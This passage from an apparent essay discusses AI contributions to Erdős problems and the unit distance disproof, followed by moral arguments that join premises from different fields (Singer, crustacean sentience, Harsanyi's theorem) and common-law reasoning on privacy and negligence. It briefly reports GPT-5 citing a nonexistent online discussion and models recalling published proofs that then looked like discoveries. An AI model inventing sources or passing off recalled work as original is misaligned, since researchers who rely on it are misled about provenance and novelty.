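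*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives later counts, up to 30 June 2026, from a public wiki of AI contributions to the problems.

| AI contribution | Number |
|---|---|
| Literature search | 77 |
| Result building on existing literature | 37 |
| Result later matched to existing literature | 24 |
| Standalone result | 57 |

Literature search is the largest group. Of the 81 results in the last two rows, 24 (about three in ten) turned out to have a counterpart in print. Google DeepMind's study of 700 of the problems had a similar mixture. Jiang and colleagues credit its system with five seemingly new solutions and eight already published ones, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) counts four autonomous solutions.

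The 57 standalone results are not necessarily 57 new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say that many of the problems solved by AI were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. To test models on harder problems, they chose 68 open problems for their difficulty and interest and gave five models up to $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 per cent), and the other four solved none. This may understate the models' ability, because a solution counted only if the model also wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

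Adamczewski and Bloom also gave the models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. In an earlier test on different conjectures, such a library made no difference to accuracy. So more literature may not help much by itself, either because the models have already learned the relevant material or because they can't identify what to search for.

### The unit distance conjecture

Three of the AI solutions were to famous problems, and mathematicians have examined one of these in unusual detail. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid has about n^(1 + c/log log n) such pairs for some constant c. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model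 had disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026).

The construction generalises Erdős's grid, whose points can be written as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The distance √m occurs often in the grid if m is the sum of two squares in many ways. The model replaced these complex numbers with an infinite sequence of richer number systems of increasing degree, taken from algebraic number theory. Golod and Shafarevich had shown long before that in some such sequences the elements do not become too sparse as the degree rises, and other researchers had used these sequences to design codes and pack spheres. In the simplified proof, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸,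 which is still enough to refute the conjecture.

The proof therefore did join separate fields, and nearly all its parts were in print. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, offers a way to think about how much it also needed further ideas. He suggests imagining the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. The hints here might include "look for a counterexample" and, later, "try number fields of increasing degree". Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short. He suspects it would be much longer for Guth and Katz's earlier proof about distinct distances, which used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He admits he is speculating, and he does not expect AI to remain limited to problems with short lists.

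According to Bloom, nobody had found the counterexample because doing so took someone who would spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, persist with number fields, and know enough class field theory (the branch of number theory that supplies the sequences) to finish. Each of these was possible, but one person was unlikely to meet all four conditions. Another of the nine, Daniel Litt, suggests that mathematicians may have missed some good results because of specialisation. This is also Swanson's diagnosis, but Bloom's list includes a second obstacle. Even a mathematician who knew both fields would probably not have looked for a counterexample, because most experts thought the conjecture was true. Widely shared moral beliefs may escape serious challenge for the same reason, and a model can pursue an unpopular line of argument without anyone having to spend a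 career on it.

### How far the later results have been checked

OpenAI has since announced many more results, and Liu's account of them shows how uneven the checking has been. In August 2026 the company released solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean proof, but researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. In September it released a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, for the case where an outside force acts on the fluid. The Lean proof is about 230,000 lines long, but critics dispute who deserves credit and whether the formal statement matches the informal one.

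In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified at the time. Within days, three were withdrawn because of a sign error and fourteen were revised. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a checking program from his own group, found mistakes in each of the eleven manuscripts he lists.

Lean can check whether a proof follows from its stated assumptions, but Jiang and colleagues stress that it cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended or whether the result is new. For most of these later results, it is also much less clear which existing ideas the model combined than it was in the unit distance case.

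### How a known result can pass for a discovery

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it predicts text better, but it does not record the source of each argument the model learns. When the model later produces a proof, it may be deriving the steps or reproducing them from a paper, and the output can look the same in both cases. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, describe a spectrum that runs from repeating a published solution towards recombining known techniques in a way that counts as real research. They warn that it can be hard to tell where a given solution lies.

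Bubeck and colleagues include a cautionary case from two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan. They asked GPT-5 how many checks a certain kind of error-detecting code needs, as a function of a number n. The model at first kept answering about n, and at one point cited an online discussion that did not exist. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant and correct proof that the code needs at least about n/2 checks. They then found a construction that matched this bound and were excited to have settled a question that had interested them for years. But Noga Alon had published the same bound nearly three years earlier, and GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was identical to his. After learning of Alon's paper, they asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session what it knew about the question, and it found the paper.

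The model's proof exactly matches a published argument, so the model more likely recalled it than worked it out. It may still have worked the proof out, since two people sometimes find the same proof independently. The false starts make this case more instructive, because a reader who watched the model fail, take criticism and then succeed would naturally conclude that it had not relied on recall.

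The earlier source need not be a research paper. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, including #397. According to Liu, #397 had already appeared as a question on the 2012 test that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The problem was still listed as open because the people who kept the list had not connected it to the test question.

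Searching again after a result appears reduces the risk. Bloom, Tao and others now post failed literature searches on the Erdős website, and Bubeck and colleagues call these a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. For Problem #728, another of the January results, a forum participant who had often found earlier solutions to problems claimed for AI searched for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognised Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution found, but concedes that one may still exist. This kind of check would be much harder in ethics, which has no comparable list of open questions with a page for each that records who has already answered it.

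## Joining moral premises to findings and theorems from other disciplines

The simplest moral join combines a normative premise from one literature with a factual premise from another to reach a moral conclusion that neither contains. Suppose a bioethicist writes that consent to an operation is valid only if the patient understands what he is agreeing to. A psychologist who has never read her work reports that half the patients at one hospital don't understand the operations they have agreed to. It follows that half the consents at that hospital are invalid. Neither of them drew this conclusion, because the bioethicist knew nothing about the hospital and the psychologist was studying how people follow medical language.

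The linking term here is "understanding". If both writers mean the same thing by it, the inference is much safer than Swanson's, because true premises guarantee a true conclusion, whereas two true claims about influence can suggest a false third one. Someone's doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument should therefore never exceed the sum of her doubts about its premises. If she is 90 per cent sure of each of the two premises, she should be at least 80 per cent sure of the conclusion. With five such premises, the minimum falls to 50 per cent.

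The two writers may not mean the same thing by "understanding", though. Perhaps the psychologist counted patients as understanding only if they could list the risks from memory a week later, which is more than the bioethicist requires. Many moral principles also hold only when nothing more important conflicts with them. Operating without valid consent is usually wrong, but a surgeon may operate on an unconscious man who is bleeding to death. So one more fact can overturn a conclusion that the first two premises supported.

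### Why facts alone do not suffice

The psychologist's survey does not by itself imply anything about what the hospital ought to do. David Hume made the general point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that moral writers start with statements about what is the case and then suddenly switch to statements about what ought to be. He asked them to explain the switch, because he could not see how the second kind of statement could follow from the first.

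The gap between "is" and "ought" leaves room for moral truths and requires only that an argument for a moral conclusion have at least one moral premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* sets out another of Hume's arguments, which is more threatening. It holds that moral judgments motivate people by themselves, but beliefs never do without a desire, so moral judgments are not beliefs and moral knowledge is impossible. If this argument succeeds, no combination of texts can yield moral knowledge.

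In 1960 Arthur Prior found an apparent exception to Hume's claim that moral conclusions don't follow from facts alone. From "Tea-drinking is common in England" it follows logically that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If this "either/or" sentence counts as moral, Prior has derived a moral claim from a fact. If it counts as factual, he can add the factual premise that tea-drinking is not common in England and derive that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Logicians have therefore had to state Hume's claim more carefully, but the argument gives nobody a reason to do anything. The only reason to accept the "either/or" sentence was that tea-drinking is common, so anyone who learns that it isn't no longer has a reason to accept the sentence.

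How far factual research can take ethics depends on how many moral disagreements rest on factual ones. Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) takes the optimistic view that discovering facts could eventually eliminate almost all moral disagreements. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia that counts against this view, two people agree that capital punishment doesn't deter murder but still disagree about whether it is justified, because one of them thinks it fits certain crimes whatever its effects. The optimistic view also relies on many facts that nobody knows how to establish, such as whether two identical copies of a mind have twice as much experience as one. A search of published work can't supply these facts, because it can find only what somebody has already discovered.

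### Singer's argument about famine

In November 1971 war, a cyclone and long-standing poverty had made refugees of at least nine million people from East Bengal. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries were wrong not to give them much more money. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
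2. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.
3. By giving to famine relief, people in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death.
4. They would sacrifice nothing morally significant by giving the money they now spend on new clothes that they don't need to keep warm.
5. Therefore they ought to give that money, and it is wrong not to.

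Premises 1 and 2 are normative, premise 3 is factual, and premise 4 is a mixture of the two. The facts came from outside philosophy. Keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, or about £1 a week per refugee, but donors had given about £65 million in total.

Singer supports the second premise with the case of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, even though he will get his clothes muddy. Almost everyone agrees, but one case can support many principles, including the narrower one that we must rescue people who are near us when nobody else will. Singer therefore has to argue separately that neither distance nor the number of other possible rescuers matters. He appeals to impartiality to argue that distance doesn't matter. To argue the same about numbers, he asks whether the passer-by would be less obliged to help if other people were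 standing around the pond doing nothing. Most critics of the argument should challenge this step from the pond to the second premise, because someone can accept the verdict about the pond without accepting the whole premise.

The factual premise made the conclusion new. Singer concedes that it may once have made sense to care more about the poor of one's own town, because people could not judge or meet the needs of strangers far away. Fast transport, instant communication and relief workers on the spot had changed that, which he said made "an important, though still unrecognized, difference to our moral situation". A new moral conclusion can therefore follow without a new moral principle, because an old principle now applies to more cases.

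Singer found an old principle that could have supported a similar argument. Thomas Aquinas wrote in the thirteenth century that whatever a person has in superabundance is owed to the poor by natural right. Anyone in 1971 could have combined that principle with the relief agencies' figures and concluded that the rich owed money to the refugees. This conclusion differs slightly from Singer's, because Aquinas held that the surplus already belongs to the poor in some sense, whereas Singer says only that keeping it is wrong. The case is still a good example of two texts, written seven hundred years apart, that together support a practical conclusion.

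Singer also describes an argument that combines true premises incorrectly. If everyone in his position gave £5, there would be enough for the refugees, and he has no more reason to give than anyone else in that position, so it seems that he need give only £5. But the premises imply this only if everyone else gives £5, and most people give nothing. A reader or language model that lost track of the "if" when combining the premises would draw a false conclusion from true statements.

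### Sentience in crabs and octopuses

In Singer's argument, the facts were fairly easy to accept but the principle was difficult. When the UK government asked whether animal welfare law should cover octopuses and crabs, the principle was the easier part, since few people deny that causing an animal needless pain is wrong. But it was unclear whether these animals feel pain.

In 2020 the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs commissioned the consulting arm of the London School of Economics to review the evidence of sentience in cephalopods (including octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and decapods (including crabs, lobsters and shrimps). Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain or pleasure. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 300 scientific studies.

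The review states the normative premise that a sentient being has interests and that it is unethical to give those interests inadequate consideration or none. The reviewers used eight criteria to establish the factual premise. Four concern the nervous system: whether the animal has receptors for harmful stimuli, whether it has brain regions that combine information from different senses, whether the two are connected, and whether painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own chemicals change its responses to harm. The other four concern behaviour: whether the animal weighs a threat against a reward, tends or guards its wounds, learns to associate harmful stimuli with neutral ones or finds new ways to avoid them, and values painkillers when injured.

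The reviewers graded their confidence that each group of animals meets each criterion. They counted high or very high confidence on at least seven criteria as very strong evidence of sentience, on at least five as strong evidence, and on at least three as substantial evidence.

| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Grade under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
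| Cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Squid | 4 | Substantial |
| Nautiloids | 1 | Below the lowest grade |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Anomuran crabs (such as hermit crabs) | 3 | Substantial |
| Astacid lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Below the lowest grade |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | Below the lowest grade |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Below the lowest grade |

The low scores mostly reflect a lack of research. Scientists have barely studied nautiloids or penaeid shrimps, and the reviewers never had high confidence that a group fails a criterion. The number of criteria a group meets is only a rough measure of the strength of evidence. Nicola Clayton, a psychologist who wrote the foreword, thought that valuing painkillers would be convincing evidence by itself, but that some kinds of learning might occur without sentience. She also asked whether the two criteria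 that involve painkillers tend to go together. If they do, meeting both would be weaker evidence than meeting two independent criteria.

Birch and colleagues nevertheless recommended that UK law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient. This required two further premises that no experiment could supply. One is that it is right to act on inconclusive evidence when animals may be suffering severely. The other is that lawmakers may generalise from well-studied species to their relatives, as they already do when they protect all vertebrates based on research on a few, such as laboratory rats. Both premises seem reasonable, and they show that even a review of scientific evidence can need several normative premises to support a recommendation.

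The review quickly affected legislation. It appeared on 19 November 2021, according to Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). The amendment that added both groups to the bill has the same date (UK Parliament, *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill*, 2021). The bill became law on 28 April 2022. The Act set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which reports on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to the effects of their policies on sentient animals. The relevant minister must reply to Parliament within three months. The Act does not require ministers to put animal welfare ahead of other concerns.

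The review had also recommended adding both groups to the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it an offence to cause protected animals unnecessary suffering. This had still not happened by April 2026, according to the Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*. The committee's argument for the change shows how findings can lose their qualifications when another document repeats them. The committee says the review found strong evidence that decapods and cephalopods are sentient, but the reviewers had used "strong" for true crabs and "substantial" for several other groups. Anyone who combined the committee's sentence with a moral premise would be relying on a stronger claim than the review made.

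A later argument about boiling crustaceans alive combines the review's findings with an older legal rule. Regulations from 2015 require people who kill invertebrates to spare them avoidable pain, but the review noted great uncertainty about which methods cause it. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) describes a letter about the legal position in Wales. According to the letter, boiling can take several minutes and causes significant suffering, and humane alternatives exist, so the suffering is avoidable and boiling is already unlawful. If a court or government accepted this argument, no new legislation would be needed. In England, the government's animal welfare strategy of December 2025 called live boiling unacceptable, as The Independent's *Boiling live lobsters to be banned in animal rights reforms* reported.

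### Insects and future AI systems

The same pattern can lead to conclusions that very few people are ready to accept. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) twice pair a familiar ethical claim with a scientific one that they consider not unreasonable.

The ethical premise in the first pair is that we owe a being moral concern in proportion to its capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience. The scientific premise is that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so if this is true of all of them, their combined capacity is at least that of 10¹³ people, more than a thousand times the human population. The welfare of insects might then be our most important moral concern.

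In the second pair, the ethical premise is that beings with human-level or better capacities for conscious practical deliberation deserve at least equal rights with humans. The scientific premise is that AI systems will have such capacities in the near future. If both are true, those systems will deserve at least equal rights, and their interests might conflict with ours.

Both conclusions could be wrong even though their premises are familiar. The first depends heavily on an insect's capacity relative to a human's, which nobody has measured. If it is one ten-billionth instead of a millionth, all insects together count for only about an eighth as much as humanity. The second depends on what "conscious" means. A researcher could show that an AI system plans and weighs options better than people do without showing that it experiences anything. A reader who joined that finding to the ethical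 premise would be using "conscious" in two different senses.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue only that if certain principles are right, humans should lose much of their priority. They allow that readers may prefer to reject a principle because they find its conclusion absurd. Their two pairs of premises also show that readers can't avoid the conclusion just by switching between utilitarianism and its rivals, since utilitarians commonly accept something like the first ethical premise and many of their opponents accept something like the second.

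### Harsanyi's theorem

A moral join can also connect an ethical idea with a theorem. The economist John Harsanyi published a well-known example in 1955. He combined the Pareto principle from welfare economics with expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed in the 1940s to describe choices between gambles. His conclusion resembled utilitarianism, the much older moral theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being.

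As Mongin (1994) summarises it, the aggregation theorem has three assumptions:

1. Each individual's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. These require, among other things, that the preferences be consistent and that mixing the same third option into two gambles never reverse a preference between them. We can then give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.
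2. A moral observer, who ranks outcomes and gambles by how good they are overall, also satisfies these conditions.
3. A Pareto condition holds. If two gambles are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

The conclusion is that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. The main idea of the proof takes a few lines for two people, Ann and Bob.

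Each pair below gives Ann's utility from an outcome, then Bob's. Suppose the outcomes include O = (0, 0), A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so the observer's utility for O can also be 0. Her utilities for A and B are a and b. Any other outcome X, say (0.5, 0.25), can be compared with a lottery that gives A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.25 and O with probability 0.25. Ann's expected utility from the lottery is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.25, the same as from X. Both are therefore indifferent between X and the lottery, so by the Pareto condition the observer is too. Her expected utility from the lottery is 0.5a + 0.25b, so that is also her utility for X.

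The same reasoning shows that the observer's utility for any outcome (x, y) is ax + by. If x and y are too large or too small to serve as probabilities, we first mix the outcome with others to bring them into range. For example, an even chance of (1, 1) or O is worth the same to both people as an even chance of A or B, so the observer's utility for (1, 1) is a + b. Both weights are positive because A is better than O for Ann and no worse for Bob, while B is better than O for Bob and no worse for Ann.

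The assumption about the observer has moral implications that are easy to miss. Suppose there is one dose of medicine, and she thinks it equally good to give it to Ann or to Bob. Under expected utility theory, she must then consider a coin toss no better than giving it to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is fairer. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that fairness should count as part of the outcome, but then the description of the outcomes already contains a moral judgment.

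The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by ten, they still represent her preferences, and if we then divide her weight by ten, the observer's ranking stays the same. To say that Ann and Bob count equally, we need some way to compare their well-being, which the theorem doesn't provide.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a more basic objection. The utilities in the theorem represent people's preferences between gambles, while utilitarians add up amounts of well-being, and the proof does not show that these are the same quantity. Suppose Ann and Bob are both cautious, so that each considers a certain well-being of 25 as good as an even chance of 100 or 0. Their utilities might then be the square roots of their well-being. If Ann has 100 and Bob has 0, their total well-being is higher than if both have 36 (100 against 72), but the sum of their utilities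 is lower (10 against 12). A utilitarian would therefore choose the first outcome, while Harsanyi's observer, giving both people's utilities equal weight, would choose the second.

Greaves (2016), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, denies that "amount of well-being" has a precise meaning of its own that the utilities could fail to match. If she is right, the example above is misleading because nothing gives the figures 100 and 36 a meaning independent of preferences. In that case, Greaves concludes, Harsanyi went as far towards defending utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask. This reply will not satisfy someone who thinks, as Jeremy Bentham did, that pleasures come in amounts. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that another reply drew on a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen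 had overlooked, but he was still not persuaded. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answered Sen by adding assumptions to the theorem that give its conclusion a utilitarian meaning.

The linking term here is "utility", which economists and moral philosophers had used in different senses. Harsanyi's proof is valid, but specialists have debated for decades whether "utility" means the same thing in both halves of it. A model that searched both literatures for shared vocabulary would have found the connection easily but had no reason to notice this problem.

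Philosophical Multicore considers part of the theorem factual, since whether a utility function can describe a person's welfare may be a matter of fact. But this part seems normative too. Experiments since the 1950s have shown that people's choices often break von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and defenders usually answer that the conditions describe how a rational person should choose. Factual research alone would therefore not establish any of the three assumptions.

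### Asking AI for proofs in moral philosophy

Harsanyi's achievement was seeing which assumptions to combine, since the algebra in his proof is easy. A 2026 proposal is to have language models look for more proofs of this kind. The reasoning is that AI will probably be worse at philosophy than at other subjects, because nobody knows how to judge philosophical work well enough to train a model on it. Proofs are an exception because people can check them. A model could try many sets of plausible axioms and report those that lead to a surprising conclusion or a contradiction. People would still have to decide whether to accept the conclusion or give up an axiom.

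In the only trial so far, a small one, the proposer asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for a new impossibility proof in each of three sessions and quickly checked the results. The first extended a theorem by Gustaf Arrhenius, who had shown that no ranking of possible populations satisfies a handful of plausible conditions. Claude argued that being uncertain between moral theories does not avoid the problem, which the proposer found somewhat interesting but obvious. The second result followed entirely from a definition. In the third session, Claude claimed that no AI agent could satisfy five reasonable conditions, but this was a special case of a theorem Sen published in 1970.

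Three attempts are too few to show what models can do. But the third proof restates a known theorem in new terms so that it looks like a discovery, as happened with the Erdős results. The second proof has a fault that mathematical checking cannot detect, because a proof can be valid but uninformative.

In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros imagine a broader project with two kinds of tool. One would connect philosophical claims across the whole field, and the other would take in hundreds or thousands of claims and work out which sets of them are consistent. Such tools could show a philosopher that her view of one subject, combined with a claim from another, has a consequence she rejects. They reasonably point out that people lack the memory and computing power to do this on a large scale. Translating the claims into a form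 a program can handle would be the hard part, since it requires deciding whether two authors mean the same thing by "utility" or "autonomy".

### Systematic reviews of reasons

Joining moral claims requires finding them first. The closest thing ethics has to the Erdős website is the systematic review of reasons, a method that bioethicists have adapted from medicine. It collects every published reason for or against some policy, much as a medical systematic review collects every trial of a treatment before combining the results.

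Daniel Strech and Neema Sofaer described the procedure in *How to write a systematic review of reasons* (2012):

1. The reviewers fix a question and decide in advance which publications will count.
2. They search databases in medicine, law and ethics with recorded search terms, and follow up books and bibliographies.
3. They read each eligible publication and extract every passage that gives a reason.
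4. They group passages that express the same reason into narrow types, and group related narrow types into broad ones.
5. They record how each publication uses the reason, including what it takes the reason to imply and whether it accepts or rejects it.

Sofaer and Strech had already completed one such review in 2011, on whether people who take part in a drug trial should be able to keep getting the drug afterwards. They identified 2,060 publications and included 75. The 75 contained 235 narrow types of reason, which fell into 36 broad types. No single publication mentioned more than 22 of the broad types or 59 of the narrow ones, even though the 75 included earlier reviews and reports by official bodies.

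These counts are some of the best evidence that moral writing is scattered. Someone who read only the most complete publication on this fairly specialised question would have found just a quarter of the narrow types of reason in print. The review lists these reasons but does not combine reasons from different publications into arguments that none of them had made. A language model could attempt that step, which would correspond to Swanson's, starting from this list.

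The number of authors who give a reason is not a measure of its strength. Forty authors may repeat a weak reason because they have read each other, while a single author gives a decisive one that nobody else has noticed. Sofaer and Strech acknowledged that they had not measured the quality of the reasons. This seriously limits the use of such a review for deciding policy, but it matters much less for discovery, where a reason that appears only once may be the most valuable one on the list.

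Giles Birchley and Jonathan Ives (2022) object to the method itself, arguing that classifying ethical concepts is already a form of argument, so no review can be neutral in the way that the word "systematic" suggests. The way reviewers group reasons supports their objection. Suppose one author says that trial participants should keep getting the drug because they took risks for the benefit of others, and another says they should keep getting it because stopping it would harm them. A reviewer could file both reasons under "what researchers owe to participants". But the first reason also applies to participants who received a placebo, and the second does not, so anyone who worked only from the broad heading would miss a difference that the next argument might depend on.

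## Drawing new principles from scattered court decisions

Court reports record moral reasoning about particular cases. Each one describes a dispute, its outcome, and usually the judge's reasons. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges make much of the law through these decisions, so lawyers often argue that a series of them supports a principle no judge has stated. Such an argument is the legal counterpart of Davies's third form of hidden knowledge, in which many weak findings together support a conclusion.

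### The cases behind the right to privacy

The best-known example is *The Right to Privacy*, by the Boston lawyers Warren and Brandeis (1890). They wanted courts to stop newspapers from printing gossip about private people and photographs of them. Defamation law could not do this because it protects only reputation, and gossip can cause great distress without lowering anyone's opinion of its victim.

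Warren and Brandeis collected older decisions in which courts had stopped someone from publishing or using private material. The judges had said they were protecting property, or enforcing a contract or a duty of confidence. Warren and Brandeis argued that these grounds did not explain the results.

| Case | What the court stopped | Ground the court gave | Warren and Brandeis's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
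| Gee v. Pritchard (1818) | Printing a private letter | Property in the letter | Courts protect even letters with no literary or commercial value |
| Yovatt v. Winyard (1820) | Using veterinary recipes that an employee had secretly copied | Breach of trust | A stranger who got hold of the book would have done the same wrong |
| Prince Albert v. Strange (1849) | Exhibiting Queen Victoria and Prince Albert's private etchings, or publishing a catalogue of them | Property and breach of trust | Copyright would not prevent a mere description |
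| Pollard v. Photographic Co. (1888) | Selling copies of a customer's portrait | Implied contract and breach of confidence | A photographer who took the picture secretly would have made no contract |

Their clearest argument against the property explanation is a hypothetical case in which a man writes in his diary that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day. Nobody who gets hold of the diary may publish the entry or report its contents. A property right in the diary would cover only the writing, so the courts must be protecting the domestic fact itself.

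Contract law also fails to explain the decisions, because someone who opens a letter he did not ask for has promised the sender nothing, yet he may not publish it. Cameras had made this problem more serious. When a portrait required a sitting, a court could find an unspoken promise between photographer and customer, but by 1890 a stranger could take a picture without the subject noticing.

Warren and Brandeis concluded that the decisions really rested on a principle of "inviolate personality", a part of each person's general right to be let alone. They then applied this principle to photographs and newspaper gossip, and proposed limits, such as allowing publication of matters of public interest and giving no remedy for most spoken gossip.

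This argument treats the decisions as data and privacy as the hypothesis that best explains them, whereas Singer's argument about famine is a deduction. The extension to photographs is less secure than the explanation, because people make letters and etchings and keep them at home, while anyone in the street can see a face. Warren and Brandeis reply that the courts had never cared about the medium, so a feeling should get the same protection whether a person expresses it in writing or in his face. This reply is stronger for a snapshot of someone weeping than for an ordinary portrait.

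Others had partly anticipated Warren and Brandeis's conclusion. Lord Cottenham had said in Prince Albert v. Strange that "privacy is the right invaded", and French law had penalised press reports about private life since 1868. Warren and Brandeis added the claim that one right explained several lines of decisions that judges had explained in other ways.

### How two courts read the same decisions

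The first important test came in New York, where a flour company had used Abigail Roberson's portrait without her consent on about 25,000 advertising prints headed "Flour of the Family". She said that people had jeered at her and that the distress had made her ill. The state's highest court rejected her claim four to three.

Writing for the majority in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co*, Parker (1902) reviewed the English cases and found that each rested on property or on a breach of contract or trust. If those two grounds cover all the decisions, there is no need for a third. However, he relied on the first judge's opinion when he found no hint of a separate right to privacy in *Prince Albert v. Strange*, and Lord Cottenham's remark came on appeal.

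Parker also objected to the consequences of a right to be let alone, which he thought would have to cover spoken comments and insults. It would also require a line between private and public people, and he thought only a legislature, not a court, could draw such arbitrary lines. He asked, for example, whether a woman who had always lived quietly should lose her privacy because an act of heroism made her famous. Wikipedia's *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (2020) reports that public outrage led New York to pass a privacy law in 1903.

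The point about spoken comments leaves out the limits that Warren and Brandeis had proposed. The question about the heroine is fairer, since they admitted that many cases would depend on individual judgment.

Three years after Roberson, the Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously reached the opposite conclusion in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co. et al* (1905). An insurance company had printed the artist Paolo Pavesich's photograph in a newspaper advertisement, with a false statement that he held its policies. The court conceded that no decision before 1890 had rested on a right to privacy. But it distinguished a claim new in principle, which a court may not grant, from one new only "in instance", which a court must grant by applying a principle the law already contains.

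The court also looked at more of the record than Warren and Brandeis had. Roman law treated merely following an honest woman in the street as a wrong. English law punished eavesdroppers and let people stop a neighbour's noise that did no damage to their property. These additions strengthen the inference, because it is harder to explain them all by property or trust. But the court also said that privacy has its foundation "in the instincts of nature" and that any normal person recognises it. This is a separate moral premise, which would support a right to privacy with little help from the cases.

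The two courts largely agreed about what the earlier judges had said, but disagreed about whether a decision can be evidence for a principle other than the one the judge gave. Most other American states eventually sided with Georgia. This is weaker confirmation of the inference than it seems, because after 1905 a court could follow the Georgia decision as a precedent without asking whether Warren and Brandeis had read the English cases correctly. By contrast, a good result in one clinical trial of fish oil doesn't cause a good result in the next.

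### The neighbour principle

In August 1928 May Donoghue drank ginger beer that a friend had bought for her. She sued the manufacturer, saying that the bottle contained a decomposed snail and that she had fallen ill. She had no contract with him, and lawyers disagreed about whether he could owe her a duty without one. In *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords decided by three to two that he could.

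Earlier courts had found a duty of care in many separate situations. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, Lord Atkin argued that there must be a general conception behind them, "of which the particular cases found in the books are but instances". He proposed that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that they can foresee would be likely to injure their neighbour. By "neighbour" he meant anyone so closely affected by an act that the person doing it ought to have them in mind.

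Scottish Archives for Schools describes this as a moral argument based on the parable of the Good Samaritan. The legal principle is much less demanding than the parable, in which the Samaritan rescues a stranger whom someone else has injured. According to a paper on the website of the Supreme Court of Western Australia, Atkin made errors in both his theology and his legal reasoning.

His inference also has a logical gap. He wrote that the duty "must logically be based upon some element common" to the cases in which courts had found it. But each decision could have a good ground without all of them sharing one, just as every child in a class can have a favourite book without all having the same favourite. Parker had read the privacy cases in roughly this way. A single principle is simpler, which is some reason to prefer it, but logic does not guarantee that one exists.

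Lord Buckmaster, who dissented, saw no such principle in the earlier cases. In one, a man sold a gun he knew was dangerous, and it exploded in the hands of the buyer's son. The son won because the seller had committed fraud. In another, a badly built coach broke down, and the injured man lost because he had no contract with the defendant. In a third, the court allowed a claim over a harmful hairwash, and one judge said the analogy with the gun case was complete if "fraud" was replaced with "negligence". Buckmaster answered that the substitution could not be made, because proof of carelessness is not proof of fraud.

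The coach case shows that a principle has to account for failed claims as well as successful ones. Someone who collected only successful claims could find an element they all shared and miss that many failed claims had it too.

### Categories that change as judges use them

The legal scholar Edward Levi thought that changes like the one from "fraud" to "negligent" were normal. In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), he described three steps. A judge sees a similarity between a new case and an old one, states the rule he thinks the old case contains, and applies that rule to the new case. The first judge may never have had that rule in mind, so the rule changes as judges apply it.

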